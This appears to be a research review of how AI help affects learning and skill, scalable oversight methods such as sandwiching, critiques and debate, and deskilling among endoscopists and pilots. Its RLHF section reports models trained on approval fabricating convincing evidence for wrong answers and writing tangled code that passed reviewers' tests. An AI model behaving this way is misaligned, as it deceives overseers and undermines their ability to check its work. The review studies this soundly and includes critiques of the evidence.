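Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once they controlled for this, the number of requests made no detectable difference. They also found that people's performance with AI overstated what they could do alone. A manager who judges a trainee by work done with the agent is likely to overestimate the trainee's own ability in the same way.

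### Hints instead of answers

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) controlled which kind of AI help learners got, rather than letting them choose between answers and hints. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to help pupils find the answer without giving it away (Tech & Learning, *High school math students used a GPT-4 AI tutor. They did worse*). A third group had no AI.

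While pupils had GPT Base, they earned grades 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI. On the later test, which they took without the tool, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without AI. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127 per cent, but its users then did about as well on the test as pupils who had practised without AI. GPT Tutor's withholding of answers therefore prevented most of the harm. Some of the harm from GPT Base may have come from its mistakes, since the American public broadcaster KQED reports that the chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly.

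Pupils who had used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have judged their learning more accurately. Those without AI reported learning more, and some who had used it wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. A company would be unwise to rely on trainees to report such gaps, but asking may reveal some of them.

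### Beginners who learned from the AI

Beginners at a hospital in China became better at working alone after using AI. He, Li and colleagues (*Tool and Trainer?*, 2025) taught 576 medical trainees to recognise lung cancer on CT scans, which are detailed X-ray images. The trainees heard a one-hour lecture and attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. They then judged whether each of 30 new scans showed cancer. The AI outlined the suspicious spot, estimated the probability of cancer and listed measurements such as the spot's size and density.

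In the first of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned trainees to have AI in the workshop, during the 30 scans, at both stages or at neither. Among trainees who judged the 30 scans without AI, those who had seen it in the workshop were right 71.0 per cent of the time and the others 67.8 per cent. In the second experiment, one group had AI for the first 15 scans but not the last 15. On the last 15, this group was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for trainees who had never had AI.

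Smaller experiments also suggest that AI can teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes one in which 12 radiology residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who studied alone scored 38 on average, compared with 52 for those who trained with AI and 54 for those taught by an expert. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, reports that medical students got better at finding hip fractures after training with AI on 100 cases, while students who trained on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a comparison group. In mathematics, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports gains of 17 per cent among people who received help written by ChatGPT and about 2 per cent among those who received none.

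### Catching the system's mistakes

The AI in the lung experiments misread five of the 30 scans, so He and colleagues could see whether trainees who had the AI during the test rejected its errors. He and colleagues reported the rates below, and the d' values are calculated from those rates.

| Trainees with AI during the test | Wrong readings rejected | Correct readings rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
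| No AI in the workshop | 66.7% | 22.8% | 1.18 |
| AI in the workshop | 65.5% | 15.5% | 1.41 |

The AI read 25 of the 30 scans correctly, so copying it would have scored 83.3 per cent. Both groups of beginners scored lower, so their oversight made the decisions worse on these scans. Trainees who had no AI in the workshop corrected an average of 3.3 of the AI's five errors but overturned 5.7 of its 25 correct readings, and scored 75.5 per cent. Those who had trained with AI scored 81.3 per cent. Training with AI taught them to overrule fewer correct readings but did not help them catch more errors.

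He and colleagues also report a more favourable result. When they counted the AI as diagnosing cancer only if it gave a probability of at least 95 per cent, trainees who had used it in the workshop rejected 81 per cent of its wrong readings, compared with 71 per cent for the other trainees. But this rule raises the number of "wrong" readings from five to 13. It also counts a trainee who saw an estimate of 80 per cent and answered "cancer" as having overruled the system, although most people would say the trainee had followed it.

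Trainees who had AI only during the test were more accurate overall than those who never had it, because they raised far fewer false alarms. But they found 71 per cent of the cancers, compared with 79 per cent for those who never had AI. That could be a worse result if a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary follow-up. Trainees who had AI during both training and the test found 83 per cent.

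Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, also examined what beginners do when an AI system errs. Eight radiology residents in Italy, four in their first year and four in their third, rated lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. They rated 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with its ratings always shown. When they had the choice, they asked for AI in 70 per cent of cases. Their errors fell as AI support increased, and agreement among them, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.79 and then 0.81.

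When the AI's rating was wrong by two to three points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. When it was wrong by more than three points, they largely stopped following it, and their own error averaged about 2.8 points. Savardi and colleagues call this resilience, but it was limited, because that average was still above the two points beyond which five expert radiologists had agreed an error was unacceptable. Nobody tested the residents without AI afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether they gained or lost skill.

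Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions only partly test fault-finding, because they measured whether developers could find an error when asked to look for one, whereas an operator must first suspect an error. The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues gave participants only correct help, so there were no AI mistakes to catch. Bastani and colleagues' main results concern pupils' grades.

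Beginners can also acquire a distorted skill by learning a system's mistakes, which Greengrass calls mis-skilling. *AI as Teammate* cites an experiment in which medical students who read misleading AI explanations became less accurate than students who read none, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. An engineer who learned database work from an agent with a faulty habit might approve that habit every time.

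### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Help from the AI | Performance without it, compared with people who never had it | Time before the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations on request | 17 points lower | None |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Answers or hints on request | 6 points lower | None |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Answers on request | 17% lower | Within one school term |
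| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Hints only | About the same | Within one school term |
| He and colleagues, second experiment | Probability and measurements beside each scan | 10 points higher | None |
| Savardi and colleagues | Rating, confidence and heatmap | Not tested | No test |

Savardi and colleagues' good results don't contradict the results showing harm, because they come from work done with the tool, which GPT Base also improved. He and colleagues' results do conflict with them. He and colleagues suggest that their trainees learned because the scan stayed in view and they still had to make a diagnosis. A developer, by contrast, can paste in code without reading it. The trainees also had a reason to try, since the top 3 per cent won a prize, whereas Liu and colleagues paid people the same whatever they answered. But the trainees could have copied the AI's reading, so the chance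 to copy does not by itself prevent learning.

Beginners probably learn more if they try to answer before seeing the AI's help. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding about time spent working alone, and most of the residents in Italy said they would prefer to see the AI's rating after forming their own. But none of these experiments randomly assigned some people to answer first, and the trainees studied by He and colleagues learned without having to do so.

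The evidence on explanations is also mixed. Bastani and colleagues' comparison is the strongest evidence that the form of help matters, because they assigned which form people received. Yet He and colleagues gave another group of trainees a workshop in which the AI showed the outlined spot and a probability but none of the other measurements. These trainees later beat the comparison group by 4.7 points when working alone. He and colleagues call this effect smaller than the fuller workshop's, although that workshop had raised accuracy by only 3.2 points in their first experiment.

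Another possible explanation is that people in some studies could learn from feedback without AI. Liu and colleagues showed everyone the solution after a mistake, Wu and colleagues showed it after every puzzle, and Shen and Tamkin's developers could run their code and see it fail. In these studies, AI replaced practice that already came with feedback. He and colleagues describe no such feedback on the 30 scans, so an AI that was right five times out of six may have been the trainees' best guide to the correct answer. If this is the reason, the booking company's engineer should practise log commands by hand, because mistakes there show up quickly. The engineer might learn more about backup failures, which can stay hidden for months, from an AI system that labels examples.

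### An hour is not an apprenticeship

Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, Shen and Tamkin's lasted at most 75 minutes, and the school experiment covered only four lessons. Nobody knows whether Shen and Tamkin's developers would have caught up or fallen further behind after a week of using Trio. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure whether people are learning but cover few of them, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned.

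A direct test of never-skilling in operators would take months. A company could randomly assign some new engineers to approve an agent's commands all week and others to spend one day a week doing the work by hand. After six months, it could give both groups the same tasks to do without AI and the same planted errors to catch, including a few that would do serious damage.

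## Experiments with overseers who know less than the system

A year of doing the work by hand might prepare the booking company's engineers to check most of what their agent does, but practice won't be enough if the agent has more database expertise than anyone the company can hire. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. An operator could use this help to decide whether to approve an output. Developers also want it for training, because they shape many models with people's ratings, and a model trained on careless ratings learns the wrong things.

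These methods are hard to test. If nobody can check a system's answers, nobody can tell whether people reached the right verdict on them.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts use the model to reach answers they trust, without expert help, and experts then grade the results. The non-experts stand in for people in a future where AI systems outdo everyone. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get only sound advice from a model trained on both medical research and debunked claims.

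Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with a language model. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others concerned 5,000-word stories that participants had only five minutes to consult.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
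|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. But these results come from only eight people, because the researchers hired ten and excluded the best performer on each task. Those two had outscored the model, so they did not fit the design. The study used answer keys in place of experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would not be possible for people overseeing a truly superior system. Even with this feedback, they were often overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time.

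The gain may also have had little to do with judging the model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests a simple strategy, which is to answer when you know and copy the model when you don't. Someone who knows 40 per cent of the answers, and copies a model that is right on 60 per cent of the rest, scores 76 per cent without evaluating any arguments. The advantage over the model alone shrinks as models come to know everything their users know.

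Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on which most people had no relevant knowledge, in law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told 192 participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Participants scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to the model. The model's first answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have scored higher by copying them.

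In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read the model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They scored 74 per cent, or 73 per cent if they also received a model-written list of points to research. Ten people who did the research without any AI also scored 73 per cent. Research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Someone who confirms one claim in a wrong answer may come to trust the rest of it. The lists were weak help, however, because experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested points would lead a beginner to useful information.

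### Critiques that point to the fault

A written critique is meant to reduce how much the overseer has to check. Suppose the booking company's agent writes a 400-line program. If a second model's critique identifies that line 40 deletes customer records before line 60 copies them, the engineer has to check two lines instead of 400. The method works if confirming a fault is easier than finding it and the critique covers the faults that matter.

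Two early OpenAI studies found that model-written critiques could help human evaluators. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own work was also harder to criticise. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that trained critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic made fewer of these false reports and caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone.

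More recent work suggests that overseers do better when they do not see the assistant's opinion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and used a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent.

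Accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when the people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had gathered. When they also saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer.

When people review only the doubtful cases, they cannot correct the AI's confident mistakes, and the averages don't show this. The published figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences and was confident about roughly 125 of them. No person saw those 125, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised accuracy above about 93.5 per cent. This way of dividing the work also ignores how much each decision matters, since a confident verdict passes without review whether the sentence gives a film's release date or the dose of a drug.

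### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models receive opposite answers to a question. Each argues for its answer and replies to the other's case, often for three rounds. A judge who knows less than either model then picks a winner. Proponents hope that a false answer must depend on a false claim, which the opponent can find and has reason to point out. The judge would then only have to decide whether that claim is true. Debate can fail if the argument containing the false claim is too long to follow, or if style sways the judge.

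Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Early results depended on what the debaters knew. Short debates did not help judges in 2022, but a 2023 experiment found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many mistakes in the 2023 consultancies arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have brought up.

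Two newer experiments recorded what people believed before they heard any argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it in 896 sessions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the topics were little-known developments in science and technology, and each participant saw a single debate or consultancy.

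| Experiment | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. The 16-point gain in the newer experiment overstates the benefit of debate, because that group started below chance and would have reached about 50 per cent by guessing again. Its percentages imply about 92 people, too few to distinguish a final score of 57.6 per cent from chance. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when several judges' verdicts were combined and weighted by confidence. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

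Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model is risky. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. In that comparison, debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four games worked less often as the overseen system became stronger.

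Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because its adviser is wrong half the time by design, while the systems people use choose the answer they argue for and are usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that argued for its own preferred answer. Neither debate experiment in the table included that comparison.

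### When training rewards approval

All these methods try to improve people's verdicts, which matters because a model trained on poor verdicts may become better at winning approval than at being right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

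*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the story task, the reward was based either on ratings of similar answers or on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programs, the models were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the checks that reviewers wrote themselves.

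| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise was not due to less effort. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the reviewers thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled reviewers far less often.

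Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was never given the stories. With full stories and a newer base model, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

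The three critics blame the missing text for the original result. But when they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, the model learned little and still did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy, so the newer base model or another change must explain part of the difference. The critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human reviewers. A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many companies shorten texts in training and that a reward model that is not given the story simulates people who have no time to read it.

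Reviewers did make more wrong approvals. The increase is some evidence of what can happen when whoever gives the reward has no access to the facts, but it is poor evidence that well-run training generally has this effect.

### The feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that tired operators could set off the same process. An operator who has stopped scrutinising an agent's plans approves them quickly. If a developer counts these approvals as successes, training favours whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next version then gives its operators even less reason to look closely, whether or not the developer intended this. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence is stronger for some of its steps than for others.

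| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Operators scrutinise less during long use | Supported by the vigilance experiments and, more weakly, by Anthropic's study of permission requests |
| Developers treat approval as success | Many train on human ratings and judge agents by users' behaviour. How many careless approvals reach training is unknown |
| Training on approval makes wrong outputs more convincing | Found by Wen and colleagues in a disputed set-up. Their critics accept that it has happened in products trained on users' feedback |
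| The new outputs reduce scrutiny further | Conjecture |

No experiment has tested the full loop, in which a model is trained on operators' approvals and people then review its decisions. A developer could train one copy of a model on approvals from the first half-hour of operators' shifts and another on approvals from the third hour, then compare how often each copy's errors get past rested reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should in any case audit approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. Developers could plant errors as one such measure, and discard the approvals from any session in which the operator missed one.

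### Whether the help teaches anything

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested over a month whether people who used a chatbot to spot misinformation would come to need it less. The 67 participants judged whether news headlines and pictures were real, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 per cent while people were using it, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 per cent lower in week 4 than at the start.

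That decline is weaker evidence of lost skill than it appears, because participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared, and those scores did not change significantly. Participants may have tired of the task or made less effort once the chatbot was no longer available. Either way, a month of correct explanations did not measurably improve how well they judged items alone.

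The other experiments give little sign of lasting benefit. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues saw every correct answer, but their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7 per cent between the first half of their questions and the second. The questions covered too many subjects to teach much content, but participants could have learned to question the model better. Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a related claim rather than the one they had seen debated. These judges scored 58.4 per cent, up from 50.6 per cent before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the difference could easily be chance, and they questioned the judges straight after the debate.

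Fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues improved with practice. After they improved, even the plain search results no longer helped them, and the more opinionated kinds of help made them less accurate. A company that gives a beginner an assistant may therefore need to test some months later whether the assistant has become a hindrance.

### Telling good help from persuasive help

How much an argument should sway a judge depends on how often such arguments convince people when true and when false. In the consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues, the adviser opposed the judge's first answer 223 times. The adviser changed the judge's mind in 75 per cent of cases when right and 51 per cent when wrong, so judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But the judges' first answers were usually correct, so the adviser was wrong in 140 of the 223 cases. Of the judges' roughly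 133 changes of mind, 62 were to the correct answer and 71 to the wrong one.

If the two rates were equal, the judge would learn nothing from being convinced, and could not discover this from the arguments, because the good and bad ones would be equally convincing. Feedback can expose a bad adviser, as it did for the students who argued with a consistently wrong AI, but overseers need these methods most where feedback is late or never comes. Bainbridge called a similar kind of checking impossible.

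A judge who knows less than the adviser can still catch false claims by checking something that does not depend on the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives guarantees based on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20 per cent and 10 per cent, at most 30 per cent of false claims survive one check, and at most 2.7 per cent survive three, provided that the checks fail independently. If the person cannot carry out any check, every false claim can survive, however long the conversation.

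Checks also stop being independent if the system has learned which ones people use, as shown by the programs that passed every reviewer's tests. The booking company's engineer may not understand a database migration, but can run it on a copy of the database and count the bookings before and after. The agent can't change that count by arguing, but a migration that kept every booking and assigned half of them to the wrong customers would still pass.

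## Records from professions: does skill survive routine automation?

To think of counting the bookings before and after a migration, an engineer has to know that migrations can lose them. Experienced engineers learned this by running migrations themselves, and they might forget it after years of approving an agent's work instead. Hour-long experiments cannot show whether they would. The closest evidence comes from doctors, pilots and accountants who had mastered a job before a machine took over part of it.

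### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals usually judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the centres used the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change,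 while the doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average.

Before the software arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on the days without it, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The uncertainty range for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

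Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors did more than 80 per cent as many examinations without AI in the second period as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to the software became less motivated and less focused without it. If so, this was not deskilling in the strict sense, and the doctors could probably recover quickly.

The most dangerous findings showed no similar fall. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per examination before the software arrived and 0.063 afterwards. They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a loss.

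### Did the doctors change or the patients?

The detection rate is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the chance that the doctor finds one in such a patient. If 40 per cent of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors' chance of finding one fell from 71 to 56 per cent. But the detection rate would have fallen just as far if that chance had stayed at 71 per cent and the share of patients with adenomas had dropped from 40 to about 32 per cent. The records list only what doctors found, so they cannot show which of these happened.

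The mix of patients may well have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for people on waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the result. However, the centres' records gave no reason for the examination in 35 per cent of cases before and 40 per cent after, so the researchers could not fully adjust for it.

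Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent looking. Without them, nobody can tell whether the doctors hurried. The periods also fell in different seasons, and the study had no comparison centres without AI to show what would have happened that winter anyway.

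The fall varied greatly between centres. The later rates here follow from the totals that Budzyń and colleagues published.

| Centre | Detection rate before | Detection rate after, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good spell to be followed by a more ordinary one. That might explain why these two centres fell furthest, but not the overall fall. If chance had been the only cause, the two centres that started low should have improved, and neither did.

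Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the software switched on. This is also below the rate before the software arrived, although this smaller difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the software had made doctors less careful and did not fully make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. An analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such software raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues propose that those trials overstate the benefit because AI had already made the doctors in the comparison groups less careful. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether those doctors had used AI.

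Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The study did not measure whether those parts improved. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

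### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a single hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. The hospital had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They left out examinations by novices.

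*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, a conference report on the same project by Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025), gives detection rates of 40.5 per cent with AI and 32.4 per cent without. To check for a loss of skill, the researchers tracked the examinations without AI in blocks of 50, using a running total that shows whether results are better or worse than a set standard. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of examinations before the software arrived continued to improve without it, while the others showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unaided detection did not decline.

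Over three years, doctors could improve for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill. A dip in the first few months might also be hard to see in such a long record. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

In February 2026 the journal published an exchange about the growths doctors found with the software. Henry and East (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that it may distract doctors from dangerous growths with trivial ones. They point to significantly higher rates of invasive cancer and of high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, in the group without AI. Okumura and colleagues give the figures in their *Reply to Henry and East*.

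| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 79 (4.6%) | 72 (3.0%) |
| Invasive cancers | 31 (1.8%) | 16 (0.7%) |

The percentages make the difference look larger than it was. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the counts of 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas are about 3.4 and 3.1 per 100 patients. The printed percentages match the counts only if they are shares of all the growths that doctors found, a total that included many small growths added by the software. The difference per patient in high-grade adenomas is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in cancers, 31 against 16, is harder to dismiss, since chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 100.

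Okumura and colleagues attribute the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, and software that helps mainly with small, subtle growths should make little difference to finding them. But Henry and East's criticism of the measure still applies. The adenoma detection rate counts a patient with one tiny growth the same as one with a large, dangerous growth, so it does not reflect decision magnitude. A doctor's rate could rise even as the doctor got worse at finding the dangerous growths.

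### What might reconcile the results

A newer Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres.

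| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers found no detectable difference between either group's rate before AI and its rate afterwards. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with any rate from about 23 per cent (a fall) to about 31 per cent (a rise), so it does not rule out a modest loss.

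Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. For the experienced Norwegians, the final examinations took place an average of about four months after those with AI, which may have given them time to regain old habits. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI in other rooms, and their unaided detection did not fall, so timing alone cannot explain the conflicting results.

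The size of the growths may also matter. The Norwegian measure excludes growths under five millimetres, so it would not show a loss of skill like Poland's if the Polish doctors mainly overlooked small adenomas. The steady number of advanced adenomas found in Poland fits this explanation.

Doctors may also differ in how much they rely on the software. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software, so they were unlikely to become dependent on it. The Norwegian doctors had to switch their software on, whereas the Polish doctors' software came on automatically. But the Polish endoscopists averaged 28 years' experience, so on Barkun and colleagues' account they should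 have been among the least dependent.

Changes in the Polish patients could explain at least part of the difference, even if the doctors did not change. The suspension of screening changed who came for a colonoscopy just as the software arrived, and neither of the other studies had a similar disruption. Together, the three studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is unlikely, but they do not rule out a small or temporary one.

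The evidence on beginners is weaker. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those taught conventionally, but the study covered only six endoscopists. The Norwegian trial was too small to settle the matter. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,370 examinations in each phase to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 per cent. The less experienced doctors did 678 before AI and 476 after it, and three of them did 25 or fewer in the final phase.

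### Recent practice and seniority among pilots

Colonoscopy combines looking, judging and handling an instrument, and the detection rate cannot show which of these has weakened. Research on airline pilots separates manual skills from mental ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator in 2014. According to Gan and Gan's summary, pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 review which found that, without use, mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

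Approving an agent's commands is almost entirely mental work. An engineer who has supervised an agent for three years may still type database commands fluently but be slower to predict what they will do. A manager who watched the engineer type would overestimate how much skill was left.

In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported how well 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school. Because the study compared pilots with one another, it shows that those with more recent practice flew better, but not that any of them had got worse. Pilots with more recent practice may also have differed in other ways, such as the routes they flew. In their reply about colonoscopy, Budzyń and his co-authors cite the study as evidence that automation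 has reduced pilots' manual skills, which is a broader claim than it supports.

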